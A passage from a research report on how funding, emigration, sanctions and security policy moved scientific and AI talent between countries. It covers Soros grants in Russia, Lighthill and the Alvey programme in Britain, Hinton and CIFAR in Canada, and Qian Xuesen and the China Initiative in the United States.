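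The grants made the most difference outside Moscow, where there were fewer other jobs and funders. In Moscow, they had no clear effect on whether people stayed in science. But among Moscow scientists who kept publishing, those who received a grant were 32 percentage points less likely to have emigrated. Ganguli found no significant effect on emigration across the former Soviet Union as a whole.

The foundation also gave an extra $1,000 to the research teams of about 2,000 leading scientists. Those team leaders published more but seem to have become more likely to emigrate, probably because they had stayed productive enough for foreign universities to want them. So a government that funds its best researchers through a crisis may still lose some of them.

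The $500 grants worked partly because Russian incomes had fallen so low. A scientist near the cut-off had published about three papers in five years and was probably not choosing between staying in Russia and a job at a top foreign university. Ganguli notes that earlier studies in richer countries found that grants had little effect, because scientists who miss one grant can often find another. But Tham and colleagues found that American laboratories that depended on a single grant lost staff when the money was just a month or more late.

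Soros never meant to support Russian science permanently. Gwynne reported in *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation* that Soros cut the foundation back after about three years, although other donors had not taken over as he had hoped. Vladimir Fortov, a former director of the Russian Foundation for Basic Research, estimated that foreign sources paid for about half of Russia's basic science in 1995.

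### Departures after the invasion of Ukraine

Russian scientists began to leave in large numbers again after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. They faced political repression, the risk of conscription and isolation from Western colleagues, rather than the collapse of the state as in 1991. In *Frontlines and faultlines*, Ding (2026) used the addresses on academic papers to trace Russian and Ukrainian researchers up to 2023. In 2023 alone, more than 5,500 scholars left Russia and published from abroad, and more than 1,600 left Ukraine. The Russians went mainly to the United States, China, Germany and Britain.

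Departures began to rise around 2020, before the war. Papers appear months or years after the research, so some of those counted in 2023 had moved earlier. The loss looks modest as a share of Russian science. Ding cites an estimate by Lovakov that Russia was losing about 0.8% of its active scholars a year.

Ding's figures need care because the study's stated definition counts scholars as departed only if none of their papers since 2014 carried an address in their home country. Taken literally, this would exclude someone who published from Moscow in 2019 and from Berlin in 2023, the kind of person the war drove away. The yearly counts may follow a looser rule.

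Ding also fitted a statistical model that separates an immediate jump in 2022 from a faster rise afterwards. The data end in 2023, so the model estimates both from only two yearly figures. Its results are also hard to reconcile with the counts, because the estimated acceleration for Ukraine, about 2,900 departures a year, is more than the total Ding reports for 2023. The counts are safer to rely on. Ding cautions against treating the results as proof of causation.

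The number of scholars still publishing from Russia fell by more than 60,000 between 2021 and 2023, over ten times the number who left in 2023. Emigration can explain only a small part of the fall. The count included only people who had first published before 2014, so it shrank as they retired and newer researchers were not added. It is therefore a poor measure of Russia's total number of researchers. Some scholars may also have stayed in their posts but published less, or published in journals that the database does not cover.

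Scientists who remained in Russia collaborated less with the West. Western and Northern Europe's share of their international collaborations fell from 35% in 2021 to 30% in 2023, continuing a decline that began before the war. East and South-East Asia's share, mostly China's, rose from 5% in 2013 to 13% in 2023. Output fell in nuclear physics, plasma physics and parts of materials science, which Ding attributes to sanctions on equipment, software and supplies.

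In most host countries, the emigrants' names moved towards the middle of the author list on their papers, which in many fields suggests that they were joining other people's projects instead of leading their own. The countries that received Russia's senior researchers therefore did not necessarily gain research leaders.

Many AI staff in companies never publish, so papers are a poor guide to their movements. The researcher Johannes Wachs used GitHub, a site for sharing code, to track very active developers who had given a Russian location in February 2021. By November 2022, 11.1% of them listed another country, compared with 2.8% of developers from similar countries nearby. A further 13.2% had hidden their location, so the true share of departures may have been higher. Those who left had been more active than those who stayed and had worked with more developers. Wachs did not count AI specialists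 separately, but they probably left at least as readily, because their skills were in demand abroad and many could work remotely.

### Yandex, chips and capital

Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine, had one of the country's strongest AI teams. In June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, it published YaLM 100B, a 100-billion-parameter language model that was one of the largest then available to download. Yandex had trained it for 65 days on 800 A100 chips from the American company Nvidia.

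The company then split in two. Its Dutch-registered parent was listed on New York's Nasdaq exchange, which stopped trading in its shares within days of the invasion. In July 2024 the parent finished selling the Russian business to a group of Russian managers and investors for about $5.4 billion. Russian rules forced sellers from "unfriendly" countries to accept a discount of at least half. The parent kept a data centre in Finland, several young businesses outside Russia and about 1,300 employees, and renamed itself Nebius Group.

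Nebius, based in Amsterdam, rents out computing power to AI developers. In September 2025 it signed a contract with Microsoft worth at least $17.4 billion. It also kept Avride, which develops self-driving cars, and Toloka, which prepares training data for AI models. The split moved skilled engineers and a valuable business out of Russia but did not create a new frontier lab elsewhere, because Nebius mostly supplies compute to companies that were already ahead.

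Russia still has AI developers. The Russian half of Yandex makes YandexGPT, and the state-controlled bank Sberbank makes GigaChat. But neither company was a frontier lab in 2026. Yandex started training YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in 2025, from the published parameters of Qwen, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Open-weight models let a country with few chips build useful systems, but they leave it dependent on what foreign developers choose to publish.

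Limited access to chips, as well as emigration, helps explain why Russia fell behind. The United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced chips to Russia as soon as the invasion began, and Nvidia stopped selling there in March 2022. Smugglers brought in some chips through other countries, but at higher prices and in uncertain quantities. Meanwhile, the leading developers were using far more chips. In 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on more than 16,000 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips, 20 times as many as Yandex had used for YaLM. Yandex would have struggled to match that under sanctions even if all its engineers had stayed.

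Foreign capital disappeared at the same time, and each loss made the others worse. An engineer without chips or a well-funded employer has more reason to leave, and investors have less reason to fund a team whose best engineers have gone. Ganguli could isolate the effect of money in the 1990s because an arbitrary date divided otherwise similar scientists. There was no comparable division among Russia's AI engineers in 2022, because sanctions and the loss of investment affected them all. The success of Nebius doesn't separate the effects of talent, chips and capital either, because the engineers who left with it gained access to Western chips and capital when they moved.

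## Britain's cut to AI research in 1973 and Canada's support for neural networks

Britain in 1973 is a simpler case than Russia after 2022, because one public funder cut its support for one field. Canada, by contrast, modestly funded neural networks from the 1980s onwards, when most experts considered that approach to AI a dead end.

### What Lighthill argued

By 1971 the Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of British university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Edinburgh, which had one of the two main groups (the other was at Sussex), wanted a DEC-10, the American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the SRC worried about the cost. Its chairman, the physicist Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill for an independent view of the field. Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician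 famous for his work on fluid flow, had never worked on AI.

Lighthill's report was less independent than it looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's private papers to show that the Science Research Council had steered him at the start. The papers also show that he spent 39 days on the report and charged £491.40.

Lighthill's survey, which the SRC published with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), divided AI into three parts. The first was automating particular jobs, such as reading printed characters, and the second was building computer models of the brain and of human psychology. Lighthill thought both respectable, though they had achieved less than people had hoped. He was much harsher about the third, "building robots", which aimed to connect the other two. It included programs that planned, interpreted scenes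 or used language in toy worlds, such as a table top with coloured blocks. This third part was most of what researchers meant by AI, so if it had no value, there was little reason to fund AI as a field.

Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the "combinatorial explosion". A program with ten options at each step must choose among 100 two-step plans but ten billion ten-step plans, so a method that works on a toy problem can fail on a slightly larger one, and a faster computer hardly helps. He argued that successful programs relied on the great deal of human knowledge their designers had put in about one narrow subject. His example was DENDRAL, an American program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. He concluded that progress would come from specialists in each subject, with no need for a general science of intelligence.

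AI researchers replied that Lighthill had misunderstood what they were doing. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland said Lighthill's middle category was basic research that the other two needed. John McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, argued that Lighthill had left out the field's central purpose, to study how problems can be solved, whether by a brain or a machine. If one took Lighthill's categories seriously, he wrote, "most AI researchers lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately". McCarthy, who had given the field its name in the 1950s, debated Lighthill on BBC television in June 1973 alongside Donald Michie, who led Edinburgh's robotics work, and the psychologist Richard Gregory.

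Some British scientists sided at least partly with Lighthill. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with him. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on AI at Edinburgh, agreed that AI's main value was in explaining the human mind, and objected only that Lighthill focused too much on the brain's hardware and too little on its software.

### What the Science Research Council did

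The SRC continued to fund some AI research. Its most visible cut was to Michie's robot, FREDDY, which could pick the parts of a wooden toy out of a heap and assemble them. The project lost its funding in February 1973, two months before the SRC published Lighthill's survey but well after officials had begun to circulate it.

Michie (1990), in a reply also titled *Lighthill 17 years on*, pointed out that the SRC's own computing committee had recommended more support for machine intelligence in a June 1972 review. Flowers had personally commissioned Lighthill's survey after reading a draft of that review, and never put the survey to the SRC's governing council. The SRC was still formally committed to expanding AI while it was cutting support for it.

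The cut hurt Edinburgh most. Michie's department had produced nearly 80 papers, books and theses between 1968 and 1973, but the university reorganised its AI groups and left him with a small research unit. James Howe's laboratory continued its robotics work and helped form a new AI department, and Sussex kept its cognitive studies programme. Edinburgh had also been an early centre of logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer draws the conclusions. Robert Kowalski, one of the founders of logic programming, continued his work in the field after moving to Imperial College London.

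Michie wrote that most of the researchers who lost their posts found places overseas, and that the most gifted were the most likely to go because they could find jobs most easily. One was Harry Barrow, a central member of the FREDDY team, who went to SRI, a research institute in California. But Michie gave no count of those who left, and he was not a neutral witness. Some departures also had other causes. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had built an influential theorem-proving program at Edinburgh, were Americans and might well have gone home anyway.

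### How much of the decline was Lighthill's doing

*Lighthill 17 years on* (Lam, 1990) gives the most convincing account of how one short survey could have such an effect. Lam, a former civil servant, had sat on a government research board and on a jury in the same period, and noticed that members of both who did not know what to think were grateful to anyone with a strong opinion and soon adopted it as their own. Most people on the committees that judged AI proposals had never read Lighthill, but they knew that an eminent scientist was against AI. The survey's reputation therefore did more harm than its text, which praised quite a lot of AI research.

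Lighthill probably doesn't deserve all the blame. If the SRC influenced his report, its leaders probably had doubts already and might have found another way to refuse Edinburgh its computer. The Edinburgh groups were also quarrelling, and Gregory had left for Bristol in 1970, before Lighthill was asked for his opinion. The historian James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, found that other departments resented the AI groups for their publicity and light teaching. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by letting the university sideline Michie. American funders were losing patience too. They had given up on machine translation in 1966, and the Pentagon's research agency cut its support for AI in the mid-1970s.

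The SRC's own experts had recommended expansion, but a contraction followed. Lighthill's survey seems to have been decisive for FREDDY and Michie's department, and to have contributed to the slow decade afterward.

Lam and Michie also disagreed about how to judge the damage. Lam argued that Lighthill could not have made his own prediction come true, because researchers around the world were working on AI and would have succeeded elsewhere if success had been possible. Michie replied that work elsewhere did little to make up for Britain's loss. A cut in one country may leave the field as a whole unharmed even if that country loses its place in it, and Michie thought Britain accounted for a substantial share of the world's best AI work in 1973.

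The Lighthill report probably did not prevent Britain from developing deep learning. Neural networks, the systems of simple connected units on which today's AI depends, were out of favour with most AI researchers in the 1970s, including many of Lighthill's critics. With more funding, researchers at Edinburgh would probably have built more robots and logic programs.

### What the Alvey programme restored

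In 1981 the Japanese government announced its Fifth Generation project to build computers based largely on logic programming, which researchers at Edinburgh had done much to develop. The British government responded in 1983 by returning to AI with the Alvey programme, in which companies and universities worked together on microchips, software, human-computer interaction and AI. The programme was worth £350 million, of which the government paid about £200 million over five years.

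The organisers avoided the words "artificial intelligence". Georghiou (2018), in *To every thing there is a season*, recalls that they invented the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems" to distance their work from Lighthill's criticism. The name affected what they funded. Logic programming fitted it well, but Michie complained that machine learning, which later became the most important branch of AI, did not.

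The programme did rebuild the academic field. The official reviewer, whom Lam quotes, estimated that it added 150 to 200 professional staff to academic AI. Stansell reported in *Alvey provides model for collaboration* that it was also praised for luring leading scientists back to Britain. The size of the recovery depends on how far the field had declined. According to *Contemporary Cybernetics*, a summary of the official evaluation, probably only one British university department could do serious AI research in the early 1980s. That seems too low, since Edinburgh, Sussex and Imperial College all had active groups, and a low starting point made the programme look better.

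Alvey did much less for British companies. Georghiou, who helped to evaluate it, found few firms willing or able to use the results, and its leading industrial partners, GEC and Plessey, kept declining. The programme also hurt its research by buying British equipment to support domestic industry. It bought an untried GEC computer in bulk for patriotic reasons, which its director later called an expensive mistake. Researchers on one project had to use British hardware instead of the American hardware they wanted, and compared the difference to that between a Trabant and a Ferrari.

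Funding fell again after the Alvey programme ended. In *The Alvey Programme*, Ostler (1990), who had helped to run the government's computing research, puts funding for the successor programme at less than £60 million over three years, or under £20 million a year, compared with £40 million a year under Alvey. He also writes of a 90% cut in funding for domestic collaboration, which is hard to reconcile with those totals. His broader complaint is persuasive, because research careers last for decades and researchers learn not to rely on a government that builds up a field for five years and then withdraws.

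### Hinton's route to Toronto

Geoffrey Hinton, a psychology graduate from Cambridge, began a doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972, while Lighthill was finishing his survey. He wanted to work on neural networks. His supervisor, Longuet-Higgins, had also worked on them but had come to prefer symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit facts and rules. Hinton persisted. In 1978, after having trouble finding a suitable job in Britain, he went to the University of California, San Diego, where a small group took neural networks seriously. After a period back in Cambridge, he joined Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 1982.

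In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published an influential paper on backpropagation, the method developers still use to train neural networks. The method works backwards from the error in a network's output to calculate how much each connection contributed, then adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error. Others had discovered the idea earlier, but this paper showed that networks trained this way could learn useful representations of their own.

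Hinton left the United States for the University of Toronto in 1987, when his work was going well. He has said that he did not want to take money from the military, which paid for much of American AI research, and that he and his wife disliked the Reagan government's policies. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) also attracted him by offering to support his position so that he could do research with little teaching.

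Geoffrey Hinton left Canada in 1998 to set up the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London, with funding from a Sainsbury family charity. He returned to Toronto in 2001.

### Small grants and a large result

CIFAR is a non-profit organisation founded in 1982 and funded by public and private money. It chooses a question, picks researchers from universities in several countries, and pays for them to meet and work together. It has no laboratories of its own. Its first programme, on AI and robotics, began in 1983 and ended in the 1990s.

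In 2004 CIFAR agreed to fund a new programme on neural networks, led by Hinton. Its members included Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Yann LeCun of New York University. The programme's early budget was reportedly about C$400,000 a year, which paid for regular workshops, summer schools for students, and some of the members' research time. Britain's Alvey programme had spent well over a hundred times as much public money a year, though much of it went to work outside AI.

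The comparison makes Canada look slightly better than it should. Universities paid the professors' salaries, and Canada's federal science council paid for many of their students. The council gave modest grants to many researchers, with few conditions, so a professor with an unfashionable idea could usually keep a small group going. CIFAR's programme brought together scattered researchers who believed in neural networks when others were rejecting their papers. It could do this cheaply only because these researchers already had jobs.

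The programme led to the 2012 breakthrough in several steps. In 2006 Hinton's group published a way to train networks with many layers, which revived interest in deep learning. By 2009 his students were using deep networks to recognise speech, running them on graphics chips made for video games. CIFAR also paid students to label small photographs by subject, and a Toronto student, Alex Krizhevsky, used the photographs to develop networks that recognised images. The collection, CIFAR-10, is still a standard test.

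Krizhevsky then worked with Hinton and another student, Ilya Sutskever, on ImageNet, a much larger collection built by an American team. Entrants in its annual contest trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Each program then had five guesses to name the object in a new photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. The Toronto network, later known as AlexNet, failed on 15.3% of the photographs, and the next best entry failed on 26.2%. Krizhevsky had trained it for five or six days on two Nvidia gaming graphics cards. Within a few years, nearly all serious work on computer vision used neural networks.

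Canadian support probably brought this result forward, but it is less likely that the result depended on it. A Swiss group led by Jürgen Schmidhuber had already won smaller image contests in 2011 with neural networks on graphics chips, and teams at Stanford and Google were training large networks. The Canadian work also relied on American images and chips. Canada clearly gained the people who knew best how to make the method work, just as demand for them began to grow elsewhere.

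### Who gained

Within months, Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had formed a company, DNNresearch, which had no products and no other employees. They auctioned it in December 2012. Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and DeepMind, a young London firm, all bid. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million because he wanted to work at Google. Google completed the purchase in March 2013. Hinton divided his time between Google and Toronto, while his two students went to work for Google in California. Sutskever left in 2015 to help found OpenAI.

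Two of DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met at the Gatsby Unit, which Hinton had set up in London. Canadian universities trained some of the researchers behind the company's best-known results. Volodymyr Mnih, who led its work on programs that learned to play Atari games, had been Hinton's doctoral student. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, had earned his doctorate at the University of Alberta. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Public and charitable money in Canada and Britain had helped train people whose work now belonged to an American company.

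The Canadian government noticed the departures, and in its 2017 budget it announced the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, often described as the first national AI strategy. The budget provided C$125 million over five years, or C$25 million a year, which was less than Google had paid for Hinton's three-person company. CIFAR ran the strategy, and most of the money went to professors' posts and research at three institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. The 2021 budget added up to C$443.8 million over ten years, including money for commercial use and computing power.

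The strategy succeeded in keeping and attracting professors. Bengio stayed in Montreal, and the institutes appointed more than 100 researchers to funded chairs. Google, Facebook and other foreign companies opened laboratories near the institutes, so graduates could find well-paid work without leaving Canada. But those companies could also leave. DeepMind opened an office in Edmonton in 2017 to work with Alberta's researchers and closed it in 2023.

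Graduates were harder to keep than professors. Zachary Spicer and colleagues used LinkedIn profiles to trace about 3,000 people who graduated in science and engineering from Toronto, Waterloo and British Columbia in 2015 and 2016. A quarter were working abroad, including about 30% of those in computer science and computer engineering and 66% of those in software engineering, and most of them had gone to the United States. These figures come from before the strategy could have had much effect, and they cover the whole software industry. Still, Sutskever's move seems to have been part of a wider pattern among people with his skills.

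### Hosting researchers and owning a frontier lab

In 2026 Canada still has many leading AI researchers but no frontier lab. Its strongest developer of language models is Cohere, which Aidan Gomez, a Toronto graduate, founded there with two colleagues in 2019. As an intern at Google, Gomez had helped to invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Cohere sells models that companies and governments can run on their own computers, and does not try to match the largest American systems. Investors valued it at about $7 billion in September 2025, a few weeks before a share sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion. Bengio's Canadian company Element AI had raised more than $250 million by 2020, when the American software firm ServiceNow bought it for a reported $230 million.

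Britain is in a different position because it hosts a frontier lab that it does not own. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and makes the Gemini models, which are among the strongest in the world. Independent British companies are mostly specialists, such as Wayve in self-driving software and Synthesia in generated video. Britain looks like a leading AI country when measured by where models are built, but it would do much worse on the separate score that Clancy and Naugle propose for how much of that capability a country controls.

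Britain gains a good deal from hosting DeepMind. The company pays British salaries and taxes, trains people who go on to found other companies, and has made London a place where researchers can change jobs without leaving the country. The government also benefits. Few governments had experienced AI researchers living nearby in 2023, but when Britain set up its AI Safety Institute that year, it could recruit Geoffrey Irving, a senior DeepMind researcher, to lead the science.

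A company's owner decides what it builds, who may use it and where the profits go. When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google, they obtained a promise that their technology would not be put to military use. They later spent years negotiating for more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it. In 2025 Google, an American company, dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. In a crisis, the United States government would also have more power than Britain over Google's parent company, Alphabet, even though many of DeepMind's researchers work in London.

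Britain might not own a frontier lab today even if it had blocked DeepMind's 2014 sale to Google. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 alone, and that year its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that the lab owed. DeepMind also used Google's computers. No British investor or public body was offering support on that scale in 2014, when DeepMind had fewer than 100 employees and almost no revenue. An independent DeepMind might have become a smaller British company, as Cohere has in Canada, or sold itself to another American buyer a few years later.

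## Chinese scientists under suspicion in the United States: Qian Xuesen and the China Initiative

Canada and Britain lost AI researchers mainly because American companies could offer more money and larger computers. The United States has also lost scientists, because officials suspected them of helping China. In 1955 it released the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen after holding him for five years, and he went on to run China's missile research. From 2018 prosecutors and funding agencies investigated hundreds of scientists, mostly over links to China. Economists have since measured the effect on research in the United States and China.

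### Qian Xuesen in California

Qian Xuesen, whose name older sources spell Hsue-shen Tsien, came to the United States from China in 1935 on a scholarship. He earned a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) under the aerodynamics expert Theodore von Kármán and joined a group there building experimental rockets. The Linda Hall Library names him among the founders of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which grew out of that work. In 1945 he went to Germany with von Kármán to question its rocket engineers, including Wernher von Braun.

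According to Macmillan's *The American Promise*, a history textbook, Qian returned to Caltech in 1949 to direct its Jet Propulsion Center and applied for American citizenship. The Communists took power in China that October. In June 1950 the American government revoked his security clearance because the FBI believed he had belonged to a Communist group in the 1930s. Qian had gone to gatherings with party members, but he always denied having been one. Persian Heritage's *Qian Xuesen* cites the historian Zuoyue Wang, who says there is no evidence that Qian ever spied for China.

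Qian could do little of his work without a clearance, so he decided to go home, but the government stopped him from leaving. Customs officers seized his luggage, which contained papers marked confidential, and immigration officers jailed him for two weeks. SpaceTech Asia reports that officials argued over whether to deport him or keep him in the country. For a time he was both under a deportation order and forbidden to leave. During five years under surveillance and partial house arrest, he wrote *Engineering Cybernetics*, an influential book on controlling complex systems.

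In 1955 President Eisenhower let Qian go, apparently in exchange for 11 American airmen whom China had captured during the Korean War, according to Qian's obituary in The Independent. The Nuclear Museum quotes Dan Kimball, a former secretary of the Navy, as calling the decision "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

### How much one scientist changed

Qian reached China in October 1955. Within months he gave the leadership a plan for building missiles, and in 1956 the government made him head of the Fifth Academy, its new missile research institute. The Nuclear Museum credits him with leading the development of the Dongfeng missiles. His role was to organise and advise, while other engineers did most of the detailed design.

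China would almost certainly have built missiles without Qian. Mao's government decided to develop nuclear weapons in January 1955, nine months before he arrived, and it needed a way to deliver them. The government gave the work priority for money and graduates, and continued it through the famine that began in 1959.

The Soviet Union also helped a great deal. Under an agreement of October 1957, it supplied drawings, specialists and R-2 missiles, which were developed from the German V-2. The first missile China built, launched in November 1960, was a copy of the R-2. The Soviet Union had withdrawn its experts by then, and Chinese engineers designed the next missile themselves. It failed on its first flight in 1962 and succeeded in 1964.

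Many of those engineers had also studied abroad. Ren Xinmin, who led work on rocket engines, had a doctorate from the University of Michigan. Tu Shou'e, who led the design of China's first intercontinental missile, had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Huang Weilu, who led the design of its first submarine-launched missile, had studied in London. All three had returned to China by 1949 without being expelled. In 1999 the Chinese government honoured 23 scientists for their work on the bomb, missiles and satellites, and 21 of them had studied abroad.

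Returning scientists were therefore essential as a group, but Qian's own contribution is harder to isolate. Hardly anyone else in China had helped to run a large rocket laboratory. His knowledge of secret American work was already five years out of date, but he could tell the leadership which projects were feasible, and he taught the first recruits. That probably saved China some years at the start, though nobody can say how many, and probably made it easier to carry on after the Soviet experts left.

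Qian's expulsion helped China, while the United States lost little by comparison and kept its lead in missiles. The United States had an intercontinental missile in service by 1959, and China did not test one over its full range until 1980.

### The prosecutions

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018 to counter national security threats from China, according to *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative* (2022), a client note from the law firm Skadden. The department told federal prosecutors to give priority to cases linked to the Chinese state, including spying, hacking, theft of trade secrets and the transfer of technology by university researchers, but the Initiative created no new crimes. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) counts 77 cases, using a list compiled by the magazine MIT Technology Review. The magazine found in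 late 2021 that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese descent and about a quarter had been convicted. The conviction rate was low partly because many of the defendants lived in China and never came to trial.

In the academic cases, the usual charge was hiding a Chinese post, grant or salary from an American funder or tax office, not theft. The Wire China reported that prosecutors had indicted some 20 academics based in the United States, only one of them for stealing secrets, and that four had by then pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial. Funders have good reason to want to know about such ties, since a researcher may owe time or results to another government.

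APA Justice's *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report* counted 24 of these cases against academics and government scientists, nine of which had ended in acquittal or dismissal. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped charges against five visiting researchers accused of hiding ties to the Chinese army, including Kaikai Zhao, who was studying machine learning. In January 2022 they dropped the case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer. They did win a conviction against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, for lying about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme. Lieber took a post in Shenzhen in 2025.

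The department ended the Initiative in February 2022. Olsen, the head of its national security division, announced the decision in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022). He defended the prosecutors' motives but said that grouping cases by country had created a harmful impression of bias. Prosecutors could still bring such cases, but his division would now supervise them and weigh whether the researcher had meant to deceive and whether national security was at stake.

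### The security case

The government had real thefts to worry about. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) quotes the government's estimate that around 60% of trade-secret theft cases had some link to China. The *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022), by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists 152 publicly reported incidents. It dates 74% of them to between 2010 and 2020, but notes that more open reporting may explain some of the rise. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal jet-engine technology from GE Aviation.

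The clearest AI case came after the Initiative ended. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while setting up a business in China. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage. Tromblay (2025) argues in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* that insiders do more damage than any other kind of spy.

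Xu and Ding both targeted companies. Thorp (2022), editor of the *Science* journals, argued in the editorial *The China Initiative must end* that the Initiative had found very little evidence of trade secrets reaching China. That seems fair for universities, which publish most of their results anyway. Supporters can reply that prosecutions deter thefts, and that deterred thefts can't be counted. But in AI the secrets most worth stealing, such as model parameters, training methods and chip designs, mostly belong to companies, so scrutiny of professors' grant forms does little to protect them.

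Whether prosecutors were biased is harder to settle. A study described in *US unfairly targeting Chinese over industrial spying, says report* (Guo, 2021) found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged with economic espionage and less likely to be convicted, as one would expect if prosecutors charged them on weaker evidence. The study came from the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans, but *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, a law review article, reported a similar pattern, though it could not rule out that real differences in offending explained some of the gap in charges.

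### Proclamation 10043 and later measures

Proclamation 10043, a visa rule that President Trump signed in May 2020, outlasted the Initiative. It bars Chinese citizens from entering on student or exchange visas to study or do research if they have ever studied at, worked for or taken money from an institution that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. That strategy aims to make civilian research serve the armed forces. The rule exempts undergraduates, permanent residents and people in fields that the government considers harmless.

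A degree from a listed university is enough for refusal, even if the applicant has done nothing wrong. The government has never published the list, but applicants have inferred from refusals that it includes Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, both of which train many engineers and computer scientists. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the rule could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year. President Biden left the rule in place, and the visa measures of 2025 and 2026 were in addition to it.

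Investigations have also increased again. *'China Initiative 2.0'* (Seth, 2026) reported that Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who now defends researchers, told a panel in June 2026 of a "large uptick" in cases involving scientists with links to China. Most had not led to charges. Fisher's clients had faced home searches and questioning at the border. In October 2026, Pentagon audits of major universities ended more than 80 research collaborations, according to *Moolenaar* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026).

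### Departures and fear

*Caught in the crossfire*, by Xie, Lin and colleagues, used the addresses on scientific papers to identify researchers with Chinese surnames who had first published in the United States and later moved abroad. According to *Reverse Brain Drain?*, Stanford SCCEI's summary of the study, 900 of these researchers left in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, and departures rose 75% after the China Initiative began. If that rise is measured from 2018, departures grew by about 7% a year before the Initiative and about 20% a year after it began. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% in 2010 to 67% in 2021.

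Life scientists were the largest group, with more than 1,000 departures in 2021, but AI researchers also left. Song-Chun Zhu, a leading computer-vision researcher, left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to head a new AI institute in Beijing.

These are counts of people, not rates, and the number of Chinese scientists in the United States who could leave was growing. Chinese universities were also offering better posts, and the pandemic disrupted careers and travel. The study has no comparison group to separate these causes from the Initiative, so the 75% is best read as an upper limit on the Initiative's effect.

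Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the winter of 2021–22. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had considered leaving the country, although 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. Among those with federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, mostly because they feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form. The respondents were volunteers, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to take part.

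### Research output in both countries

Scientists who stayed did less influential work. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health began its own inquiries into undisclosed foreign funding, which had covered 214 scientists by July 2021. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied the effects by comparing 35,140 American biomedical researchers who had written papers with colleagues in China with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. After 2018 the first group's output of papers fell by only 2.1% relative to the second's, but citations to its papers fell by about 10%.

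The gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic. It was no larger at universities with publicly reported investigations than elsewhere, so the investigations seem to have affected far more people than they targeted. Some of the 12 scientists whom Jia and colleagues interviewed had stopped working with Chinese partners, losing access to equipment and a source of good students. The fall in citations may partly reflect other researchers' reluctance to cite the affected scientists.

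Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, matched 6,926 scientists across science and engineering who had often written with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After 2018, the first group received 17.5% less federal money per year. By the end of 2021, 92% of them were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others, and the losses were concentrated in fields that included engineering and computing. The study could not separate money that agencies refused from money that the scientists never requested.

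Many of the scientists changed research subjects, as Gang Chen did when he moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Those who switched generally lost less funding, but switching did not help scientists who were younger, of Asian descent, or in the most sensitive fields, such as electronics and nanotechnology.

The China Initiative may not have caused all of the harm. Flynn and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8% to 11% less productive, but many of the effects they measured began around 2016, two years before the Initiative, and extended to people with no professional ties to China. They attribute these effects to a hostile political climate, of which the prosecutions were only a part. They also found that these researchers were 10% more likely to stop publishing, though in AI someone who stops publishing may have joined a company.

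Chinese science also suffered. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compared researchers in China who had worked closely with Americans to those who had worked closely with Europeans. The first group lost 6% of their yearly citations and about 9% of their papers in top journals, and the best researchers lost most. A rough calculation suggests that without the restrictions, China would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000, though its total kept rising. Flynn and colleagues found little or no decline among researchers in China who had cited American papers, but those researchers could go on reading the papers, whereas the ones Aghion and colleagues studied lost co-authors.

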